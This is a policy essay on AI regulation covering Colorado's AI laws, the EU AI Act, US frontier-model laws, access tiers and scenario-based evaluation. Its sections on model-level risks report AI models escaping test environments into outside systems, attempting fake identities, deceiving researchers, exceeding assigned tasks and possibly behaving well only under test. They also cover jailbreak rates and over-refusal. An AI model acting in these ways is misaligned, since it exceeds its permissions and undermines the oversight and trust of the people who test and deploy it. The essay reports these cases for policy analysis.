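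Developers and deployers of such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Developers had to give deployers documents on the training data, the system's known limits and how they had evaluated it. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and write an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days after a substantial modification. Each assessment covered the system's purpose, data, discrimination risks, performance metrics and safeguards. Deployers also had to notify people, explain unfavourable decisions, correct wrong data and, where feasible, let a human hear appeals.

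The act required less of firms than scenario-based evaluation does. Firms had to document their evaluations, but the act did not prescribe any particular test, and it dealt only with discrimination. If a chest-pain service had missed heart attacks equally often in every group, it would not have breached the duty of care. The film chatbot would only have had to tell users they were talking to an AI, unless that was obvious. So supporters were right that the burden on plainly harmless products would be negligible. The disputes were about ordinary business software close to the threshold for stricter duties.

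The act also tried to protect small firms, but its exemption left out those most likely to be doing something new. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and a public statement about its systems if it used the system as the developer intended, shared any equivalent assessment the developer had given it, and did not train the system on its own data. A ten-person recruitment agency that bought a standard screening tool could meet these conditions, but it lost the exemption if it improved the tool with its own records. A ten-person start-up that developed such a tool was never exempt.

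Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations". In his signing letter, he described a "complex compliance regime" and worried about its effect on an industry important to the state, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* reports that he also objected to the law regulating the results of using AI "regardless of intent". Four weeks later, Polis, the attorney general and the bill's Senate sponsor promised in an open letter to revise the law before it took effect (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). They relayed warnings from local businesses that a broad definition of AI and compulsory disclosures could bring prohibitive costs and make it harder to raise capital. These forecasts came from companies that would bear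 the costs, but the law's own sponsor took them seriously enough to propose enforcement after the fact instead of compulsory disclosures.

In March 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed House Bill 2094, which would have put similar duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. He argued that the bill would burden small firms and start-ups without large legal departments the most, and that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and the use of data already protected consumers.

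Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, also became a critic. During the 2024 debate his office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails, The Sum & Substance reported. A year later, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called the act problematic and asked for a year's delay. He argued that because more and more software contains AI, a duty on everyone who deploys it would reach many organisations unprepared for impact assessments and leave his department with a "massive enforcement challenge". He wanted start-ups exempted. He objected mainly to who had to do the work, since he still thought a reasonable duty on developers would focus on "appropriate testing and oversight".

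In August 2025 the state moved the compliance date from February to June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado*. xAI sued in April 2026, making six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), and the US Justice Department moved to join the case against the law. HR Dive (2026) reports that a magistrate judge then paused enforcement at both sides' request.

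In May the legislature replaced the act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), whose duties begin on January 1, 2027. The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6, after passing the first act 41 to 22. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both, said of the first act that "it was pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

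| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, yearly and after major changes | None |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | None |
| Documents for deployers | Developers, including how they evaluated the system | Developers, on uses, training data and known limits |
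| Notice and data correction | Deployers | Deployers |
| Human review of unfavourable decisions | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

The duties in Colorado shrank over two years, which counts against the claim that tiers only grow. The European Union has likewise postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Because enforcement in Colorado was paused and the law was replaced, there is no record of how many products the assessments would have stopped or how much discrimination they would have caught.

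It is still unclear which tools the rewritten law covers. The new act applies to a tool only if it "materially influences" a decision, and in October 2026 the attorney general's department published draft rules on what that means. Under the draft, the department would presume influence whenever the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the output was consistent with the final decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation.

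A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a loan officer and a program each judge 90% of applications correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of applications and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% even if the officer sees the score and ignores it. If each is 95% accurate, they will agree on 90.5%. The presumption would apply whenever they agreed, so it would apply more often as both became more accurate. A lender could rebut it by showing that the officer had reviewed the information independently, but would need records to prove this even for decisions that the program never affected. Without some such presumption, however, any lender could claim that an officer who merely clicked "confirm" had exercised independent judgement.

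Crenshaw also complains that the draft goes beyond the statute. It would make deployers name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, schools and employers, although the statute requires only "types, categories, and sources". The word "sources" gives the department some support. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and notes that the department has published no quantitative estimate of what compliance will cost. Technology and banking groups also raised concerns about the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

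### Existing law and liability instead

Critics of laws like Colorado's usually prefer to rely on existing rules. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, would first use existing agencies, regulations and court remedies, and look for actual cases of discrimination instead of requiring every firm to search for possible ones.

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, has been a prominent opponent of compulsory algorithmic impact assessments. A discussion under one of his essays in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, sets out the main objections. Discriminating with AI is already illegal. How to weigh a tool's risks also depends on the business, so a standard assessment will probably drift towards "politically convenient issues", costing money while missing the risks it was supposed to find. One contributor makes an exception for narrow uses such as Clearview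 AI, a facial recognition service.

Another reader replies that doctors have to prove their competence before they practise, even though patients can sue them afterwards, and suggests a similar certificate for AI that does a doctor's work. Critics who prefer existing sector law to a new AI law may still be choosing tests before launch, because existing law often includes premarket review. In the United States, a chest-pain service that counts as a medical device may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, and Colorado's new act exempts devices under that agency's oversight from most of its provisions.

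Pure liability is a different proposal with advantages. It needs no tiers and costs the maker of a harmless product almost nothing. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes also has a reason to run every worthwhile test, and it knows its product better than any regulator does.

Suppose a product has a 5% chance of causing $20 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. A scenario test that costs $100,000 would let the firm fix faults and halve that chance, cutting the expected harm by $500,000. A firm liable for all the harm and rich enough to pay for it would save that $500,000, so it would run the test even if no law required it. A start-up with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the test saves it only $25,000 on average, and it will skip the test. Even the rich firm will skip it if victims can prove the cause of only a tenth of the harm, because the test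 then saves the firm only $50,000.

Compulsory insurance could fix the first failure, since an insurer that has to pay the full $20 million would want to see test results before setting a premium. It wouldn't help with harm that nobody can trace. At the signing of the 2026 act, the president of Colorado's Senate, James Coleman, described a job applicant who hears nothing back, applies again two weeks later under a different name, and gets the job. Most people apply once and never learn why they were rejected. Irreversible harm is even harder to address, because damages come too late for a patient who has died, and no firm could pay for harm large enough to disrupt a whole society.

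Colorado's replacement law tries to make enforcement after the fact work. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, a deployer must tell the person what part the tool played and how to request the tool's name, version and developer. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years. In discrimination cases, courts will divide fault between them, and a developer is not liable under these provisions if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended or advertised. The act also voids contract terms that would shift the cost of one firm's discrimination to the other, so both keep an incentive to take care.

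The act's enforcement provisions are weak. It gives individuals no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties. Until 2030, firms generally get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act, unless they broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. This may do little to deter a firm that compares the price of a scenario test with its chance of being caught.

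### Who has to produce the evidence

In Colorado, neither businesses nor consumer advocates could point to results from the law they were arguing about. That leaves open who should have to prove their case first. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 article in *Science* by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that lawmakers should build AI policy on credible evidence. An opponent of tiers can take this to mean that no one should require testing until someone has shown that the untested products do harm.

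Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned against that conclusion earlier the same year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that if regulators must meet a very high standard of proof before they act, they will neglect risks that are hard to study, and companies will have little reason to study them. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first rules should help produce evidence, and that regulators should not have to wait for that evidence before adopting them. Bommasani and colleagues are closer to this view than their title suggests, since they also want policy to generate evidence, partly by encouraging evaluation before release.

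The reply is convincing for disclosure. A firm that has already tested its product can hand over the results with little more than paperwork, so even a modest chance that they reveal something important justifies asking for them. Casper and colleagues also include risk assessments, by the developer and by outsiders, among the rules they favour. For a few very large developers, these assessments cost little compared with training a model, but a $100,000 scenario test is not a small expense for a start-up that has to commission one.

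Testing has to prevent much more harm than disclosure to justify its cost. Suppose a regulator guesses that 5% of the products in some class are harmful, and that either measure would catch 90% of them, which is generous to disclosure. If disclosure costs $2,000 per product, it pays for itself once a harmful product does about $44,000 of damage. The $100,000 test pays for itself only at about $2.2 million. Before requiring the test of every firm in the class, the regulator needs some evidence to expect damage on that scale. That evidence is easy to find for medical advice, since the effects of an untreated heart attack are well known, but harder to find for software that sorts job applications.

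To learn whether a class of products is dangerous, though, the regulator only needs to test a sample. Take the 1,000 products from the earlier example, with a full test that costs 100 units and catches 90% of harmful ones. If the regulator picked 66 at random and every one passed, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the class was harmful. That would cost 6,600 units instead of 100,000, and the public could pay, since it gets the answer. The argument from missing evidence therefore supports costly testing of a sample. A permanent duty to test every product has to be justified by the protection each test gives that product's own users, and critics can fairly ask for evidence that it protects them at a reasonable price.

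Under Colorado's new act, people will receive notice that a tool influenced a decision about them, and from 2028 the attorney general will report the number of enforcement actions each year. But the notices will not show whether a tool rejects one group more often than another unless someone collects and compares the outcomes. The 2024 act would have required each deployer to analyse that risk every year in an impact assessment, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

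## The case that testing by use misses serious risks

Businesses in Colorado objected that sorting AI by its use demanded too much of them, but critics concerned with safety think this approach is too lenient. These critics agree that a chest-pain service needs testing in its own setting, but they argue that a regulator could test every risky product and still miss serious dangers, because some dangers exist in the model before anyone builds a product on it.

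### An ability that comes with every product

The firm behind the film chatbot would check that the chatbot's titles exist and its age ratings fit. It would have no reason to check whether the underlying model can break into a company's computers, which the newest models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

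AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions a misconfiguration in the test. The result therefore shows what the models can do, not what a customer could get from the film chatbot. A criminal would be unlikely to use the chatbot anyway, because the developer sells direct access to the model. The critics argue that the ability is present whatever the product, and that no sensible test of a harmless product would look for it, so somebody has to test the model itself.

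Few deployers could do so even if they wanted to. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its network, Constantin reports, and had help from a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Suppose an evaluation of that quality costs $1 million and a thousand products use the model. If the developer pays for one evaluation, the cost is $1,000 per product, but if each product's deployer had to commission its own, the total would be $1 billion. For dangers that all products share, evaluating the model is both cheaper and safer.

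Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, in which a model sees only an innocent email, applies less well to a model that carries out a whole break-in, because that model sees almost all of the attack. Even that doesn't establish whether the network's owner has hired it, since security firms do the same work legitimately. A model-level evaluation can't establish this either, but it shows how strong the safeguards need to be. OpenAI defines its highest danger level for hacking, "Critical", by what a model can do, without mentioning a product or a user. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

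### Harm before there is a product

Within about a week of each other in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had escaped and got into outside computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards and monitoring, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

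These accidents are a problem for escalating evaluation, because it puts the models that look most dangerous through the most realistic tests, where they have the most freedom to act. The evaluation itself can then cause the harm it was meant to measure. Evaluators still need realistic tests, because multiple-choice questions would not have revealed what AISI found. But they need secure facilities to run them in, and any estimate of the cost of the upper levels of testing should include those facilities.

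Companies also use some models internally that they never sell. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release the model and described it as one of many exploratory versions.

By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the models had proved hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and they disagree about whether the problem is fixable. One proposal under discussion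 was to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A law organised by use is hard to apply to such models because they have no customer and no advertised purpose. It could still cover them, because writing software inside an AI company is a use that a legislature could put in a strict tier. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act instead exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That line is hard to draw for Model 2, because a model that writes much of the code behind a commercial product may well be essential to it.

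### Companion chatbots in a light tier

Some products cause serious harm in uses that the law treats as low-risk. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, looked like entertainment. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the characters. Other families filed similar suits. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of them, including Garcia's, so no court decided how far the chatbot was to blame. By then the company had barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, about three years after it opened the service to the public.

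Companion chatbots are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. But the Act does not require providers to test how months of conversation affect a lonely teenager. If a provider advertised the same chatbot as a treatment for depression, it would probably count as a medical device and face outside assessment. Other governments have rules specifically for these products. China regulates humanlike chatbots, and since January 2026 California's Senate Bill 243 has required companion services to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

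A scenario test would suit Character.AI well, though critics sometimes cite the product as a reason to test models instead of uses. Its users include unhappy adolescents, the task is companionship over weeks, and the harm is a chatbot that deepens a crisis. An evaluation of the model's ability to hack or to help build weapons would have found nothing relevant. The sorting failed because it put the product in a tier where nobody had to run the right test.

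The case also weakens the argument for relying on liability alone. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company says its platform drew a bid of just over $32 million at auction, subject to court approval. A family with a new claim against a bankrupt company has to compete with other creditors for whatever is left.

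### The EU's separate duties for models

Lawmakers have answered the first of these criticisms by adding rules for models themselves to those for their uses. The EU was early to do this with its AI Act, which normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and give downstream providers the information they need. Free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities are advanced enough for harm to spread widely. The provider of any model that poses systemic risk has further duties.

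Regulators need to know which models pose systemic risk before anyone has tested them thoroughly. Article 51 therefore presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. If 10,000 chips each performed 400 trillion operations a second, reaching that threshold would take about a month and cost about $14 million at $2 per chip per hour.

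The threshold mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case about a model's systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or its number of users.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by red teaming, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act.

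The code's safety chapter begins with risks. A provider must consider at least four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For example, a gang with no expert knowledge might use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The provider also has to decide in advance how much risk it would accept. It then tests the model, combines the results with other evidence to estimate the risk, and compares the estimate with that limit. If the risk is too high, the provider must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too.

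A provider may do less, such as going without outside evaluators, if its new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. The new model must not raise materially different scenarios, score more than negligibly higher on up-to-date, inexpensive benchmarks, or have any known feature that would add risk.

This is a sensible way to save work on a cheaper version of an existing model. It will seldom help with a flagship, since companies usually release a new flagship because it scores higher. AISI's results suggest that regulators should be strict about the condition on scores. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the institute's network and GPT-6 Astra always did, so an assessment of the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

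The code gives providers a great deal of discretion, because they write the scenarios and set the limits themselves. It also does little about models that stay inside the company. It calls for periodic, lighter evaluations during development, but the Act's duties apply only if the model eventually reaches the market.

### Three state laws

American states have followed with laws aimed at the largest developers. The table draws on California's statute and on summaries of the other two laws, *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the trade publication The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

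| Law | Takes effect | Covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
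| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of its size threshold. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a size threshold but requires less of developers. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law does not require any particular test or set a pass mark. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest firm subject to the full duties and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories.

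SB 53 covers models that a company never sells, which the EU's rules largely don't. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks. The public doesn't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

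The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out most other harms. If a chatbot contributed to the deaths of 60 teenagers in separate incidents, those deaths would not meet the definition, even with clear evidence of the chatbot's role.

Illinois goes furthest on verification because it brings in an outside auditor. How much this adds will depend on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is only the company's own framework, a developer with a lax framework can pass.

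### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, 17 months after President Trump revoked an earlier order by President Biden (PPC Land). On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

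The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

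The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This fairly describes what went wrong over the summer, so the accord addresses risk inside the laboratory more directly than the AI Act does. But its enforcement is much weaker, because the pledges are voluntary and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The timetable also lets a company hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

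### Access tiers

Developers have meanwhile created their own tiers, which sort customers instead of uses. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and offered it to selected organisations so they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. Early users included large technology companies and banks, and by June Anthropic had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). That month Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that safeguards pass some of the public's requests to a weaker model.

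OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. In September it announced that it would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. The public version also refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

Access tiers draw more on the argument that context matters than any other response to dangerous models. They let a developer help a bank's security team and refuse an anonymous stranger who types the same request. The developer can do this only after a model-level evaluation has shown which abilities need restricting, so the context-based and model-level approaches depend on each other.

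However, users can sometimes get past the barrier between tiers. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made twenty attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones may alert OpenAI, which also monitors accounts for this reason. Stricter refusals also have drawbacks. Anthropic had to revise its models after customers complained that they refused too readily.

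Access tiers also have no effect on models that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. In 2025 AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and the gap has narrowed since, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute cautions that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps. If they do, restricting access gives defenders some months to prepare, which helps only if they use the time.

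### A release that tests stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at tasks done without human assistance. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

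This is good evidence that model-level evaluation can stop a commercially important release. A test of the film chatbot would probably have missed the problem, since recommending films gives a model little chance to go beyond its task. The developer's single decision protected every product that would have used the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Further training may have corrected the bad behavior in that time, or it may have taught the new model to behave well only when it seemed to be under test. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened. The shelving did not slow the growth of hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's network in 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rates the new model "Critical".

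Companies can read similar evidence differently. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking ability, though no law required it to do so. The same month, Anthropic concluded in a report that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards the report described, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies chose their own standards and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

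### Poor proxies and the charge of capture

Google and Newsom's objection that computing power does not measure danger applies to the size thresholds in these laws. The thresholds also differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to the EU's strictest duties for models but has none under SB 53. But a crude threshold is acceptable if it only triggers an evaluation. Evaluating harmless models would cost relatively little because so few companies train models this large. A $1 million evaluation would add about 7% to the $14 million cost of computing for a model at the EU's threshold, and less than 1% at California's. Dangerous models that fall below the threshold are more worrying, since distillation can give a small model dangerous abilities. The Commission can partly address this by using its power to designate smaller models.

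Revenue is a worse proxy for danger because the two are barely related. There is a good reason to use it, which is that it shows which companies can afford to comply. But a laboratory that was funded by investors and used its models only internally would have almost no revenue, so it would escape SB 53's rules on internal use even though it is the kind of company those rules ought to cover.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed going further, with a federal law that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. It would also impose a wait, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected that this was "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies would shape regulation to suit themselves.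 Leading laboratories do have the expertise to influence what the tests measure, and if the government could block training, established firms would have a reason to lobby for it to do so whenever a rival approached the frontier.

Still, the waiting period would burden the leading companies most, including Amodei's own. Sacks also welcomed the September accord as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Under the accord, the companies set their own standards and hire their own auditors, which gives them more control over the rules than they would have under a captured regulator. An auditor whom the government chooses and pays would address the concern about capture better than having no auditor.

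### What the added rules concede

Even with these measures, testing by use is not enough. The EU's law is the main example of sorting AI into tiers by use, but the EU added duties for models because a list of uses could not cover what a general-purpose model might do. California, New York and Illinois then wrote laws that focus on developers and barely mention products.

The new rules still use scenarios, but in a different role. Under the code of practice, the provider starts with a way of doing harm and asks whether the model would make it easier, regardless of the model's intended use. AISI's network is one such scenario.

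Testing by use is still necessary under the new rules. A model could pass every evaluation for hacking and weapons and still fail to help a patient who leaves out a symptom, as users did in a study by Bean and colleagues. Testing is efficient when the developer tests once for the dangers that all products share, and each provider or deployer tests for the harms of its own use. Both kinds of testing could still miss a companion chatbot that runs on a small model, because the model falls below the thresholds and the use is in a light tier.

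## Whether scenario tests predict what happens in use

Testing protects the public only if the results resemble what happens once people use a product. Researchers could check this directly by testing many products, releasing all of them, including the ones that did badly, and counting the injuries. Nobody would allow that for a chest-pain service, so researchers usually compare a cheap test with a more realistic one. If the results differ, a regulator who saw only the cheap test could have made the wrong decision, but even if they match, both tests may fail to predict what happens in real use.

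### Three kinds of test on the same chatbots

NIST tried out its plan for three levels of testing in a pilot, ARIA 0.1. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven chatbots for one or more of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a person's dietary needs, and in Pathfinder, it had to plan a trip without inventing facts. The scenarios are harmless stand-ins. For example, spoilers represent private or dangerous information, and invented landmarks represent any falsehood that a model states with confidence.

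For model testing, NIST sent each chatbot a fixed set of prompts: three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. Red teamers then tried to make the chatbots break their guardrails, the rules on what to reveal and what to withhold. Refusing to share permitted information also counted as breaking the guardrails. Field testers asked about their own meals, trips and favourite series for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations.

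NIST combined all this into a risk index from 0 to 10, on which higher scores mean more risk. *Branching Out* (2025) describes the method, which it calls a "measurement tree". The tree starts with scores for single questions, such as whether an annotator saw a broken guardrail or how complete a tester found the answers. The scores that NIST (2025) published for three example applications fit these rules. The annotators' score is the mean of their answers, and the field testers' score is the median of theirs. The scores for red teaming and field testing are each the average of an annotators' score and a testers' score. Model testing involves no human testers, so its score is the annotators' score alone. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

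NIST warns against comparing applications because each had a different task. The relevant comparison is between the levels for a single application. The last column recalculates the field result using only the five annotator questions that model testing also used.

| Example application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, shared questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |
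| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |

In tests with scripted prompts, the Meal Planner looked much riskier than it did with ordinary people, and the TV Spoilers application looked safer. A regulator who used the scripts as a first screen might have sent the Meal Planner for expensive testing and let the other two applications through.

The rise in the risk score for TV Spoilers is less alarming than it looks. Field testers gave TV Spoilers a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers but 5 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, so its field score was high mainly because people found it mediocre. Annotators saw less evidence of broken guardrails in the field (3.26) than in model testing (5.00). The field score also depends on how answers are combined, and would have been about 3.46 if NIST had used the mean of the testers' answers instead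 of the median. On the questions asked in both model and field testing, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.00 to 0.59.

The Meal Planner's gap hardly changes on the shared questions, so it needs another explanation, most likely the script. All eight prompts are about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and they include requests on behalf of a vegetarian, someone with coeliac disease and someone who wants the meat "the more raw, the better". Few people planning dinner make such requests. Even the red teamers, who were trying to cause failures, produced a lower score than the script.

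The pilot can't show which level of testing best predicts real use, because it didn't observe any. Even the field testers were following NIST's instructions. There were so few prompts that one badly chosen question can change a score substantially, and the published scores have no margins of error, which NIST hopes to add. In 111 of 741 judgements made before calibration, annotators could not tell whether a chatbot had broken a guardrail. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* explains that NIST sets no pass marks, so a regulator can't tell from the scores what to approve. NIST has continued the work, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

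The pilot shows that the same application can look safe or risky depending on who types the prompts, and that a single risk score can fail to distinguish a dull chatbot from a dangerous one.

### Where the right answer gets lost

In the much larger study by Bean and colleagues, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, and the participants took part between August and October 2024.

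The researchers also found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. About 26 percentage points of the drop therefore came from conversations in which the model never mentioned one, often because the user had left something out. At least another 34 points were lost afterwards, when users wrote down their own conclusions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Users were hardly better at picking out the right ones, as 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct. An evaluator who read the models' replies to real users, but not the users' conclusions, would have missed more than half of the drop.

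For a chest-pain service, choosing the right care matters more than naming the illness, and testing the models alone was less misleading about that choice. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases when tested alone, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group, who mostly used search engines and trusted websites.

One pair of conversations shows how the failures arise. Two participants, both playing a patient with bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the pain came on suddenly. A doctor writing a test case would include that detail, so the model would probably pass.

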